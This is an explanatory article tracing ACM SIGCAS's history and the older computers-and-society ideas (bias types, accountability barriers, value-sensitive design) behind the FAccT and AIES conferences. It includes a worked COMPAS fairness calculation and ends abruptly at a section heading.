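# ACM SIGCAS and the origins of AI accountability and fairness research

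## What is SIGCAS, and what did it do before AI accountability was a field?

SIGCAS is the Special Interest Group on Computers and Society of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional and scholarly computing society founded in 1947. Its members write, teach and argue about the social effects of computers and the duties of the people who build them. This kind of work began in the late 1960s, both inside and outside SIGCAS, and all of it makes up the computers-and-society tradition.

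In the 2010s a research community formed around a narrower subject, the decisions that algorithms make about people. Some of its members study algorithmic fairness, which covers whether automated decisions treat people and groups justly and how to measure and correct unfairness. Others study algorithmic accountability, meaning the arrangements that require those who build or use an algorithm to explain its effects and answer for them. This accountability field has two main conferences, FAccT (the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society).

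The overlap in subjects and the ACM name on both conferences may suggest that the newer field descends from SIGCAS, but ideas and institutional support can be passed on separately. Researchers can take up an idea, such as value-sensitive design (a method for considering the values of everyone a technology affects while designing it), without any contact with the organisation whose members first discussed such ideas. An organisation can also found or fund a conference whose participants have never read its newsletter.

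### ACM and its special interest groups

ACM divides much of its technical work among special interest groups, or SIGs. Each covers one subject and has its own officers, members, publications and conferences. SIGAI, for example, covers artificial intelligence, and SIGCHI covers human-computer interaction. The groups answer to the SIG Governing Board, on which every regular group has a seat. The board forms groups, sets the policies for managing them and recommends their dissolution, as its chair, Jens Palsberg, explained in the *SGB Annual Report* for 2023–24. In spring 2024, the group for the programming language Ada merged into the larger programming-languages group.

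The bylaws that ACM (2005) adopted for SIGCAS give it a broad subject and modest powers. Its role is to bring together computer professionals, specialists in other fields and the general public to address the ethical and societal impact of computers. It publishes *Computers and Society* and, "as resources permit", sponsors conferences and organises working groups. It can supply technical information to ACM's Council, but may represent ACM externally only with authorisation from the Council or ACM's Executive Committee. Non-members of ACM may join and vote, but their votes cannot exceed half of the total. ACM's rules override SIGCAS's where the two conflict.

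### Founding and early politics

The earliest trace of the group is a petition from May 1969, when ACM members were collecting signatures for a new "Special Interest Committee on the Social Implications of Computing", according to *News* (1969), a column in the society's monthly magazine, Communications of the ACM. The subject and timing make this very probably the origin of SIGCAS, although the name was different and the committee was only a proposal. ACM had both special interest committees and special interest groups at that time, and *On ACM special interest groups and committees*, also in Communications of the ACM, covered the activity of both for the year to August 1971. SIGCAS may well have gained its name and status after the petition. Its newsletter started in 1970.

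During the 1960s and 1970s, ACM's members argued over what stance, if any, their society should take on the Vietnam War, the women's movement and the human rights of computer scientists in the Soviet Union. *SIGCAS in the early days* (Toland, 2016) gives SIGCAS a leading role in influencing ACM's position on such issues, though that does not mean SIGCAS's views prevailed. The article also follows SIGCAS's relations with ACM's management and the changing interests of its members over the first twenty years. It was excerpted from a chapter for a book on ACM's history and appeared in SIGCAS's own publication.

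These quarrels were about how a professional society should act. A member who wanted ACM to speak out on Vietnam was asking whether computer scientists, as a body, had political responsibilities, while a researcher who tests a hiring algorithm for discrimination today is studying what one system does to the people it ranks. Both assume that technical people are responsible for more than technical quality, but the researcher needs data, methods and access to systems, which a resolution of ACM's Council could not have provided.

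### What the newsletter printed

*Computers and Society* gives a better idea of the members' everyday interests. According to the computer science bibliography dblp (*SIGCAS Computers and Society, Volume 6*), the 1975 issues opened with Melvin Bockelman on the privacy and security of computerised criminal justice systems. Robert Gillespie and Alan Shaw described a university course on computers and society, James Poage wrote about federal law on the right to privacy, and Patrick Ward wrote the eighth instalment of a series on computers in popular literature. By the autumn of 1982, the contents ranged from the "micro-computer revolution" to a reading list on computing and organisations, according to a bibliography hosted at Virginia Tech. The March 1994 issue included an article on computers in political elections and one looking back on ten years of research into the psychological impact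 of technology.

Bockelman's subject comes closest to the later accountability field, in which criminal justice became a standard example. Judging by the title, though, the concern in 1975 was who could see the records and how safe they were. Algorithmic fairness starts from the decisions that courts or police base on such records, and a system can treat one group of defendants worse than another even if its data is secure.

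These issues devote a good deal of space to teaching, which probably helped spread ideas. SIGCAS has also published interviews with its award winners. C. Dianne Martin, who received its Outstanding Service Award for 2002, traced a lasting passion for the subject to a 1970 course on computers and society at the University of Maryland.

SIGCAS was never the only organisation doing such work. The International Federation for Information Processing, whose members are national computing societies, also had a technical committee on computers and society. In 1977 that committee set up its first two working groups, one on computers and work and the other on "social accountability". The committee was thus using the word "accountability" some forty years before FAccT.

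### Professional ethics

Two strands within the tradition place responsibility differently. Professional ethics places it with the individual practitioner. Don Gotterbarn, one of its best-known advocates, won the 2003 Making a Difference Award, the other of SIGCAS's two annual awards. In the award interview with SIGCAS, Gotterbarn described leaving philosophy teaching in the mid-1970s for computer consulting, with no academic training in computing, and being "amazed at the kinds of critical projects I worked on". Jim Moor, who also won that year, had a similar experience in the early 1970s. While programming logic software for students, Moor realised that a programmer could observe and record what the students were doing.

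An untrained consultant had ended up on critical projects, and a programmer had gained power over students that nobody had meant to grant. Neither was described as malicious. A code of ethics is one response to such situations because it sets out what practitioners owe to people who cannot check their work.

ACM adopted a code of ethics in 1992 and replaced it in 2018. The code belongs to ACM as a whole, but SIGCAS's newsletter published debate about it. The June 1994 issue, as listed in dblp's *SIGCAS Computers and Society, Volume 24*, carried a thematic analysis of the 1992 code by C. Dianne Martin and David Martin, and "A Scandinavian view" by Bo Dahlbom and Lars Mathiassen.

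Vicki Hanson, ACM's chief executive, presented the 2018 revision of the code to the heads of the SIGs a few months after its approval. According to ACM's *SIG Governing Board Minutes* (2018), Hanson described the code as a set of talking points rather than a list of "do nots", and as a basis for making ethical decisions, "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems". Hanson also noted that the code applies to ACM's members, whereas ACM's new anti-harassment policy covers anyone who takes part in an ACM event.

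ACM's code of ethics can do only so much for accountability because it binds only ACM members. Nobody needs to belong to ACM to write software, so a company can build a harmful system entirely with non-members. Even among members, a code that works by prompting reflection depends on someone noticing the problem beforehand. Much of the unfairness that researchers now measure in algorithms shows up only across thousands of decisions, so a conscientious programmer reading the software might see nothing wrong. Still, the code gives an engineer who does notice a problem a recognised standard to cite to an employer.

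### Social analysis of computing

The other strand focuses less on the individual and more on the organisation using the computer. Its leading figure was Rob Kling, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, and later at Indiana University. Kraemer (2004), in *Rob Kling Remembered*, traces this work to the URBIS project, a study of computing in American city governments.

In *Learning About Information Technologies and Social Change*, Kling (2000) described how the question behind that research changed. In the 1970s, Kling and several colleagues set out to learn how computerised information systems affected work, relations with clients and the distribution of power within local governments. They found that the cities actively shaped how they used the technology. In some, a professional city manager or central finance department kept strong control over new systems, and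 the technical staff worked from the centre. In others, departments such as police or planning ran their own computers with their own staff, and more of the systems served the needs of departmental managers. Anyone who wanted a new system had to mobilise a whole organisation. The researchers called this combination of equipment, people, governance and policy the "local computing package".

The existing distribution of power in a city shaped its computing package, and the package shaped which information systems the city had. Using those systems in decisions such as the annual budget hearings tended to strengthen whichever groups controlled the package. Kling called this pattern reinforcement politics. It implies that the same software can have opposite effects on power in two cities, so inspecting the software alone will not reveal which effect to expect.

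Kling argued more generally against technological determinism, the view that a technology has the same social effects wherever people adopt it. Studies had found that computers centralised some organisations and decentralised others. Studies of computers' effects on work had found that clerks did worse on average than professionals, and that secretaries sometimes gained more than the workers, mostly women, who processed transactions in the back rooms of banks and insurance companies. How workers fared depended in large part on the relative power of their occupation.

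Kling conceded that questions whose answers depend on context do not produce snappy sound bites, but the findings can still help someone decide whether to install a system. They concern who controls the system and how much power the affected workers have, both of which an investigator can establish before it goes live. The findings are less helpful on remedies. Knowing that a budget system favours the finance department does not tell a city what a fair one would look like, and Kling's account includes nothing like the numerical definitions of fairness that later researchers worked out.

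SIGCAS mainly circulated this research. Its newsletter printed a book review by Kling in 1975 and three consecutive pieces in the autumn of 1982, including the reading list on computing and organisations. By Kling's account, the research articles were scattered across journals in several fields, including communications, information systems and computer science. He popularised the term "social informatics" partly so that people could find them.

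Kling also wanted computer science to make this work part of the discipline. *Organizational Analysis in Computer Science*, a 1993 working paper by Kling, begins with the trouble American computer science had in showing that it was broadly useful enough to justify its research funding. Three months later, in March 1994, the newsletter published Kling's nine-page article "SIGCAS' crisis and its role in advancing social analysis in computer science". The title suggests that Kling, one of the tradition's most prominent researchers, thought SIGCAS was in crisis and linked its future to the standing of social analysis in computer science.

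### SIGCAS today

The group has survived on a small scale. In the *SIGCAS Annual Report* for July 2023 to June 2024, Michelle Trim, then the chair, wrote that membership was steady and leaned towards older adults. A revived series of talks on work in progress was held about every other month for some 30 people. The report's entry for significant papers in new areas was "NA". Trim called a shortage of volunteers the biggest problem. The recruitment of a newsletter editor in July 2024 "finally" brought the executive committee to four members.

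SIGCHI reported about 5,400 members, 26 conferences and 271 volunteer roles for the same twelve months. SIGCAS could hardly match those figures, since human-computer interaction is a large research field with an industry behind it, but they give an idea of what it takes to run major conferences every year. SIGCAS had nothing like those resources. Trim also worried about ACM's move to open-access publishing because the group lacked the revenue to absorb the costs, and described *Computers and Society* as a publication without peer review, frequent issues or significant traffic.

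SIGCAS lists five officers for 2026. Samuel Mann is chair, and Chinasa T. Okolo edits *Computers and Society*. The others are Brian Krupp, former chair Doug Schuler and former vice-chair Bill Hefley. Okolo became editor in August 2024, and volume 53 has since come out in three issues, in spring 2025, winter 2025 and 2026. The publication's editors are phasing out the word "newsletter" to better suit its content.

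SIGCAS also sponsors two research conferences. COMPASS, on computing and sustainable societies, took place online from 27 to 31 July 2026; SIGCHI co-sponsored it in 2024. GoodIT, on information technology for social good, met in Pisa from 2 to 4 September 2026. Both are mainly about using computing to support sustainability, marginalised communities or the United Nations' development goals. This aim differs from holding the makers of harmful systems to account, although a single project can pursue both.

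AI comes up in the group's own events. In March 2024 Chiara Gallese of the University of Turin gave a SIGCAS talk on social bias in AI systems, and in May Trystan Goetze spoke on "Soothsayers, Illusionists, Con Artists, and 'Artificial Intelligence'". By then researchers on those subjects had been meeting at FAccT and AIES for six years. In 2026 the executive committee added an informal coffee hour for members to get to know each other and share ideas about the future of SIGCAS, and set aside part of the November session for survey results.

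## Which ideas in AI accountability research came from the older tradition?

Accountability researchers still rely on concepts from the 1990s, when few computer systems learned from data. The human-computer interaction specialist Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum classified the ways a computer system can be biased. Nissenbaum also described four barriers to accountability, and Friedman led the development of value-sensitive design.

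To see what each body of work contributes, suppose a vendor sells a company a model that ranks job applicants. The vendor trained it on the company's records, so it gives high scores to people who resemble past employees whose managers rated them well. A recruiter sees the applicants in ranked order, twenty to a screen, and rarely looks beyond the first screen.

### Three kinds of bias

Friedman and Nissenbaum published "Bias in Computer Systems" in ACM Transactions on Information Systems in 1996. They called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. A random fault that loses one applicant's form is not bias, because it follows no pattern. Systematically refusing loans to people who have repeatedly failed to repay is not bias either, if their record is a reasonable ground for refusal. Since "unfairly" calls for a moral judgement,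 measurement alone is not enough to decide whether a system is biased.

Their first example was airline reservations. In the 1980s American travel agents mostly booked through Sabre, which belonged to American Airlines, or Apollo, which belonged to United. Both systems favoured journeys that stayed with one airline. A traveller flying from Phoenix to New York with American and on to London had to change planes in New York whichever airline flew the second leg, yet the ranking put American's London flight above the British airline's. This systematically disadvantaged foreign airlines with few flights inside the United States. The display made this worse because each screen showed only a handful of flights, and agents made about 90% of their bookings from the first screen.

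The paper sorts bias by its origin. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarizes it, preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices, technical bias comes from technical constraints, and emergent bias arises in the context of use.

The hiring model could have all three kinds of bias. If managers used to rate women lower than men for the same work, the ratings carry that preexisting bias into the model. The twenty-name screen is a technical constraint that produces bias if candidates from one group regularly rank just too low to appear on it. Emergent bias might appear if the vendor sells the model in another country, where it gives low scores to good qualifications that were absent from its training data.

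The remedy depends on where the bias came from. The company could discard the old ratings or redesign the screen, but neither would help applicants in the second country. Tests before the first sale would probably have missed their problem, so somebody has to keep checking the system while it is in use. The classification does not include a limit on acceptable bias or a way to calculate it. Researchers on algorithmic fairness later worked on both.

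### Four barriers to accountability

Nissenbaum set out the barriers in a 1994 article in *Communications of the ACM* and in a 1996 essay, "Accountability in a Computerized Society", in *Science and Engineering Ethics*. The same issue carried a commentary by Szolovits (1996), "Sources of error and accountability in computer systems".

The argument starts from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame, which holds that people are to blame for a harm if their faulty actions caused it. Accountable people step forward to answer for such harms. Nissenbaum feared that computerisation was making this rarer, and distinguished accountability from liability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) explains, liability means finding someone to compensate the victim, after which everyone else may escape responsibility. Accountability applies to everyone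 who contributed, and knowing they may have to answer for a harm gives them a reason to take more care.

Nissenbaum's main case was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. In the mid-1980s it gave six patients massive overdoses, contributing to three deaths.

The barrier of "many hands" arises when so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to say who is to blame. The Therac-25 shows that this can happen even with a single programmer. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that one person wrote the software over several years, building on code for an earlier machine. But AECL, the manufacturer, also chose not to duplicate all the hardware safety mechanisms of the machine's predecessor, the Therac-20, and relied more on software. The Therac-20 had related software problems,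 but its hardware interlocks had prevented injuries. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the two machines shared some routines.

The second barrier is the belief that bugs are inevitable, which makes preventable errors look like bad luck. In its March 1983 safety analysis, AECL left out any remaining programming errors. It also gave no justification for its estimate that the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy was one in 100 billion. Software of that kind was bound to contain some errors, but AECL chose to leave them out of the analysis, and someone could have been held accountable for that choice.

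Blaming the computer is another way to avoid answering for harm, but the Therac-25 is a less convincing example of this because AECL defended its machine for months. In February 1986 the company told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible and that no other incidents had occurred, although it had been notified of one in Hamilton, Ontario, the previous July. After an overdose in Tyler, Texas, a month later, it suggested that the hospital might have an electrical problem. The machine went back into service there on 7 April and overdosed another patient four days later. The computer was blamed more afterwards. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* notes the machine's reputation for one of the worst bugs in history, but attributes the accidents largely to the machine's overall design.

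The last barrier is ownership without liability. Nissenbaum pointed to software licences in which a manufacturer claims ownership of a product but disclaims responsibility for its quality. AECL claimed proprietary rights to the Therac-25's software design. In one lawsuit, the company gave the lawyers no information about the programmer, and the parties settled before anyone could take the programmer's testimony.

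### The barriers in machine learning

Nissenbaum and three co-authors returned to the barriers in a FAccT paper, *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022). The paper combined the earlier account of blame with the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability. He defines it as a relationship in which an actor must explain itself to a forum, which can question it, judge it and perhaps impose sanctions. Any such arrangement has to settle who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. The forum may include journalists, regulators or professional societies as well as the people harmed.

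Machine learning adds to the problem of "many hands" because different people may define the task, collect the data, train the model, evaluate it and monitor it after release. Developers also build on general-purpose models from other companies, which many people helped create. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing a harm through this chain as a technical challenge that researchers can address.

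The excuse that errors are inevitable has become more plausible. Statistical models almost always make some mistakes, and developers usually distrust one that is 100% accurate because it has probably fitted its training data too closely. The paper gives the example of a hypothetical skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. Its developers can describe wrong diagnoses as expected if it reaches that accuracy, or blame a bug if it falls short. The patient gets no answer in either case, even though people decided that a 6% error rate was good enough.

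Developers can also blame mathematics. When critics found racial bias in a tool for predicting reoffending, its maker, Northpointe, replied that different mathematical definitions of fairness were incompatible and pointed to one by which the tool showed no bias. Developers may also blame chance, for example when changing the order of the training examples noticeably alters how well a tumour detector works. Cooper and colleagues object even to the popular phrase "accountable algorithms", because only people and organisations can owe anyone an explanation.

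The paper's discussion of ownership describes vendors who cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out. The old excuse was to blame the computer, but the paper notes that a manufacturer may instead blame the human user, as has happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

An applicant whom the hiring model wrongly ranks 300th could run into all of this. The recruiter can point to the ranking, and the vendor can say some errors are normal. If the vendor built on another company's language model, that company can say it never intended the model for hiring. The applicant may complain to the employer, but that does not create a forum that can make the vendor explain itself.

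Cooper and colleagues propose auditing every stage of development, not just the finished system, and setting standards of care for reusing models. They also favour strict liability, under which the party best placed to prevent a harm pays for it even if nobody proves fault. This would help the applicant, who could hardly find out which of several companies made the mistake. But under Nissenbaum's distinction, strict liability secures compensation rather than accountability, and a large vendor might treat the payments as a cost of business.

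The authors find some encouragement in research on algorithmic fairness. Many computer scientists came to expect the people who build models to correct discrimination, rather than dismissing it as a bug or an inherent property of statistics.

### Value-sensitive design

Computer ethicists usually took a system's design for granted and asked how people should use or regulate it, as Brey (1998) observed. Value-sensitive design raises ethical questions while designers can still change the product. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (2006), Friedman, Kahn and Borning use "value" to mean anything a person or group considers important in life, such as privacy, friendship or morning tea.

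Designers can begin with a value, a technology or a context of use, according to the Public Sphere Project's *Value Sensitive Design*. They then identify direct stakeholders, who interact with the technology, and indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without using it. In the hiring case, the recruiter is a direct stakeholder, and an applicant whose CV the software ranks is an indirect one, with far more to lose. A vendor that consults only its customers will learn what recruiters want but overlook the applicants they reject.

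Designers then carry out conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, repeating them as they learn more. Friedman and colleagues illustrate them with a project on cookies, the small files that websites store on visitors' computers. The team began with a conceptual investigation of what informed consent means online. Drawing on the ethics of research with human subjects, they developed five criteria. The website must disclose likely benefits and harms, and the user must understand them, be competent to decide, act voluntarily and have a clear chance to accept or decline.

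A technical investigation examines the technology itself. The team used the criteria to assess how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer had changed since 1995. By 1999 both browsers gave users more information and more choice, but they still did not explain the potential harms and benefits of a particular cookie, and they still accepted all cookies by default.

The team then redesigned the Mozilla browser. A sidebar showed each cookie as it arrived, with third-party cookies in red and the rest in green. Clicking a cookie opened its controls.

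Empirical investigations study the people who use a technology or live with its effects. Here the team evaluated its designs during development and found a problem with its original definition of consent. People who face constant requests may stop paying attention and accept or refuse automatically. The team therefore added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, which many of today's cookie banners would not meet.

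In a conceptual investigation of the hiring model, the designers would ask what fairness to applicants requires. Should two people with equal experience get equal scores, or should the ranking make allowances for someone who spent five years caring for a parent? In the empirical work, they could interview recruiters and rejected applicants, and record how far down the list recruiters read. In the technical work, they could find out which CV details raise or lower the score, then try showing all qualified applicants in random order. Recruiters might complain that this takes too long, and the designers would then return to the conceptual question of how much speed to give up for fairness.

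The approach has since gained more methods. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017) surveyed fourteen, beginning with the analysis of direct and indirect stakeholders.

### Whose values?

Friedman and colleagues tell designers to ask how to trade off competing values, and whether a moral value such as privacy should outweigh an aesthetic preference, but they give no rule for answering. The recruiters' complaint shows why this is a weakness. If recruiters want speed and applicants want their CVs read properly, the company paying for the software will probably get its way.

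Researchers also dispute whether any values are universal. Friedman, Kahn and Alan Borning held that some are. In 2012 Borning and Michael Muller recommended tempering that position. They also wanted researchers to put their lists of values in context, give participants a stronger voice in publications and make their own voices clearer. A ready-made list can influence what researchers notice, especially outside the culture where it was written. In *Values and Ethics in Human-Computer Interaction* (2018), Shilton still listed the question of whose values to consider among the field's continuing controversies.

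Defenders can reply that the original position already allowed for cultural differences. Friedman and colleagues argued that a universal value takes different forms in different places. Their example is a family in an igloo, which has no separate rooms but still has conventions that protect privacy. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the position ignores culture, but it does little to resolve conflicts. An employer and an applicant can both believe in privacy and still disagree about whether the employer may search the applicant's social media.

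Defenders of value-sensitive design have largely conceded the criticism about conflicts between values. Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021) included power and the prioritising of values among eight "grand challenges" for the approach. A more modest argument for it is that it makes designers identify who loses from a decision and discuss trade-offs they might otherwise make without noticing. The discussion helps a rejected applicant only if someone acts on it.

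Machine learning creates a further difficulty because, as Steven Umbrello and Ibo van de Poel argued in 2021, an AI system can adapt after it is designed in ways that undo the values built into it. In the hiring case, retraining the model every year on new ratings could bring back a bias that the designers had removed. Umbrello and van de Poel proposed applying value-sensitive design throughout a system's life and supplementing stakeholders' values with published principles for socially beneficial AI. Such principles would make it harder for a vendor to choose only convenient values, but they would still need interpreting.

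### Inheritance or rediscovery?

The four barriers are the strongest case of direct descent from the older tradition. Nissenbaum helped revise them for machine learning, and the revision appeared at one of the accountability field's conferences. But the barriers also draw on earlier ideas from outside computing. Feinberg was a moral philosopher, and an article on AIhub credits the problem of many hands to Dennis Thompson, a political theorist.

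The history of research on bias is less clear. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, which cites the three kinds of bias, algorithmic bias had emerged as a full academic subject by the late 1990s. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) places the growth of awareness about bias in data-driven systems in the previous fifteen years, beginning among data-mining researchers and "echoing older concerns of bias in computer systems". Those researchers could have rediscovered the older concerns independently. Someone who finds that a model treats two groups differently can recognize a problem without having read a paper from 1996, and a later citation does not show that the paper prompted the work.

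The older analysis also seems to have spread less widely than its vocabulary. In *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021) reviewed 310 articles and found that most research treated unfairness as a technical matter. They argued that unfairness also has social and organisational sources, and that it depends on how technology and social structures affect each other. Friedman and Nissenbaum had already made much the same point with their categories of preexisting and emergent bias, as had Rob Kling in his studies of city governments.

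Value-sensitive design has an acknowledged connection to the computers-and-society tradition. Friedman, Kahn and Borning named four related approaches: computer ethics, Kling's social informatics, research on cooperative work, and participatory design, in which users help design their own systems. But value-sensitive design belonged institutionally to human-computer interaction. Friedman introduced it in 1996 in *interactions*, an ACM magazine for that field, and the fuller account of 2006 appeared in a book on human-computer interaction in management information systems. Friedman's edited volume for CSLI Publications reprinted the bias paper and the accountability essay as its first two chapters.

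None of these founding texts appeared in a SIGCAS publication. No SIGCAS award or newsletter article has been found for Friedman or Nissenbaum, whereas Don Gotterbarn received the award and Kling wrote for the newsletter repeatedly. One small documented link is that Friedman, Kahn and Borning cite, among other works on social informatics, a 1998 article by Kling and Susan Leigh Star that first appeared in *Computers and Society*.

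## How did FAccT and AIES begin, and what part did SIGCAS play?

FAccT grew out of a workshop at a machine-learning conference. AIES was a joint project of ACM, its AI group SIGAI and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a separate scientific society. There is no known record of SIGCAS helping to found either one.

### From a workshop to an ACM conference

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, and Solon Barocas, who studied the social effects of data mining, organised the workshop *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* in 2014 at the conference now known as NeurIPS. Its abstract refers to "growing anxieties" about machine learning in employment, healthcare, policing and other fields. The abstract cites a White House report from the same year, which warned that decisions based on big data could be discriminatory even without intent.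 The report also expressed alarm about an "impenetrable set of algorithms" and called for more technical expertise to stop discrimination.

The organisers turned these worries into questions for machine-learning researchers. They asked how a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, could stay accurate without discriminatory bias, and whether it would still work once people knew which signals it relied on. For example, an applicant who learns that hiring software rewards a certain phrase can add it to their CV. The organisers also wanted practical ways to test whether existing classifiers complied with a policy, and asked which "formal fairness properties" were meaningful.

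The abstract mentions neither SIGCAS nor computer ethics, but a short call for participation is unlikely to list all its influences. Barocas did have a link to the older ideas. He wrote a 2014 book chapter on privacy and big data with Helen Nissenbaum, who had described the four barriers to accountability twenty years earlier.

The workshop became a series, and researchers started similar workshops on recommender systems and language processing. The community held its first full conference, then called FAT*, at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018. In a press release preserved by ACM FAccT, the organisers said they expected more than 450 people. The event sold out, according to the following year's call for papers.

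Barocas was general chair. The programme had 17 peer-reviewed papers, and the two that won prizes show the range of work the organisers wanted. In one, Aditya Krishna Menon and Robert Williamson measured how much accuracy a classifier loses when it has to be fair. In the other, Alexandra Chouldechova and three colleagues studied a risk model that helped child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screen hotline calls. The keynote speakers were Latanya Sweeney, a data privacy researcher, and Deborah Hellman, a law professor.

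ACM was not yet a partner. Foundations and technology companies funded the conference, and its proceedings appeared with the Journal of Machine Learning Research. The conference became affiliated with ACM in 2019. ACM FAccT's *FAccT Conference By-Laws* (2020) define an affiliate as a professional organisation that helps host the yearly conference. They list ACM itself, rather than one of its SIGs, as the affiliate as of January 2019, and also name ACM as publisher.

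Under the bylaws, the organisers of each year's meeting file ACM's paperwork and get its approval for the budget. FAccT's steering committee votes on the general chairs and the location. It must also approve new members of the executive committee, which sets the conference's strategy. ACM therefore has some control over the money, but FAccT's researchers choose their own leaders and papers. They could join ACM without coming under SIGCAS or any other SIG.

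The conference took the name FAccT in early 2020. According to the bylaws, the change happened on 25 January, but according to the conference's website, it happened just after that year's meeting in Barcelona.

### Fairness as something to measure

Machine-learning researchers supplied the numerical tests for unfairness that Friedman and Nissenbaum's classification of bias lacked. They typically compared how a system performed for different groups, such as how often it wrongly labelled members of each group as dangerous. An outsider who has the system's outputs and a record of what happened later can calculate these figures without seeing the software, so a vendor's trade secrets are less of an obstacle.

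In 2016, journalists at ProPublica compared how COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for predicting reoffending, treated Black and white defendants. Among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23% of white defendants. Northpointe replied that a high score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Chouldechova's *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) explained how both claims could be true.

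The base rate is the share of a group that reoffends. Precision is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The true positive rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags, and the false positive rate is the share of people who do not reoffend whom it flags.

In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 20%. The tool seems to treat them equally, because its precision and true positive rate are 80% in both groups.

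| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 200 |
| People flagged wrongly | 100 | 40 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A person in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as such a person in group B. The general formula, with *p* for the base rate, is:

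false positive rate = (*p* / (1 − *p*)) × ((1 − precision) / precision) × true positive rate

For group A this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. For group B it gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%.

The formula comes from counting people, so it holds for any algorithm and any amount of training data. The true positive rate and the base rate fix the number of correct flags, and precision then fixes the number of wrong flags. Dividing the wrong flags by the number of people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate, so that rate can have only one value.

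Tuning the tool can only shift the inequality from one measure to another. Its designers could lower group A's false positive rate to 5% and keep precision at 80%, but the tool would then catch only 20% of group A's reoffenders, compared with 80% of group B's. Or they could raise group B's false positive rate to 20% and still catch 80% of its reoffenders, but only half of the tool's flags in group B would then be correct, and it would wrongly flag 120 more people. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the tool never flags anyone wrongly (a tool that flags nobody meets this condition, but is useless).

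Northpointe was therefore right that the definitions conflicted, but the conflict did not show that it had chosen the right one. A court that detains people on the basis of a flag has a strong reason to care about false positives, since each one could mean jail for someone who would not have reoffended. If a flag only leads to an offer of help with housing, a missed case may matter more. The formula shows the trade-offs, but someone still has to choose between them and answer for that choice.

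The base rates may also be wrong. Courts and researchers usually count new arrests or charges, because they cannot observe every crime. If the police are quicker to arrest members of group A for the same behaviour, the records will overstate that group's base rate. This is an example of what Friedman and Nissenbaum called preexisting bias. A tool can reproduce this bias even if it perfectly satisfies a chosen fairness measure on the recorded data.

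Numerical definitions of fairness are easy to reuse because the same calculation works for loans, bail and job applications. This helped the field grow, but it also let researchers say little about any particular setting. Lenders and Oloo (2024), in *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, reviewed 1,570 papers in computer science and law. Only 12% of those from 2016 focused on a specific domain, such as health or criminal justice, compared with 28% of those from 2023. Many papers tested a general method on the COMPAS data without otherwise examining criminal justice, and computer scientists were less likely than legal scholars to focus on one domain. Rob Kling had found that the effects of a city's software depended on who controlled it, so he would probably have wanted many more papers to study specific domains.

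### AIES and the AI societies

ACM SIGAI's *New Conference* (2017), published on 20 September, announced that AAAI and ACM had "joined forces" to start AIES. The call named data bias, regulation, the loss of jobs and value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people value. Its topics included fairness and transparency, but also "Human-level AI" and "Controlling AI". The abstract of the 2014 workshop had nothing like the last two.

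The AIES organisers wanted philosophers, economists and lawyers as well as computer scientists, so they let authors publish a one-page abstract in the proceedings and keep the full paper for a journal. Computer scientists often treat a conference paper as a finished publication, but journals in other fields may refuse work that has already appeared in full. The programme chairs also came from different fields. Francesca Rossi of IBM and the University of Padova covered AI, the economist Jason Furman covered its effects on work, and Huw Price of Cambridge covered philosophy. dblp's *AIES 2018* lists the legal scholar Gary Marchant alongside them as an editor of the proceedings.

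The first AIES conference was held in New Orleans from 1 to 3 February 2018, three weeks before the first FAT* conference. The programme guide, *The First AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2018), lists AAAI, ACM and SIGAI as organisers. The sponsors included IBM, DeepMind's ethics group, and two organisations concerned with threats to humanity's survival, the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. SIGAI's newsletter, *AI Matters*, listed AIES among the conferences the group had sponsored that year.

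AIES's *Organizing Committee* (2023) lists the same three bodies as organisers. Rossi chaired the conference that year, and Sanmay Das, who also chaired SIGAI when it submitted its 2023–24 annual report, was one of the programme chairs. In that report, Das included two AIES prize-winners among the notable papers from conferences that SIGAI sponsored or cooperated with, but the lists of those conferences omit AIES. The omission may be a clerical error, or SIGAI's formal role may have changed.

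The ninth AIES meeting took place in Malmö, Sweden, from 12 to 14 October 2026, with Virginia Dignum and Petter Ericson of Umeå University as conference chairs. ACM published the first proceedings, and AAAI has since taken over. AAAI (2026) still calls the event the AAAI/ACM conference, and AAAI's *Partnerships* names ACM as its partner.

The calls have changed in emphasis. In 2017 the organisers wrote that AI was "becoming more pervasive". AIES's *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026) describes AI systems as part of the infrastructure that shapes governance, work and knowledge production. Kling had studied city computing in much the same way.

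### ACM's policy statements

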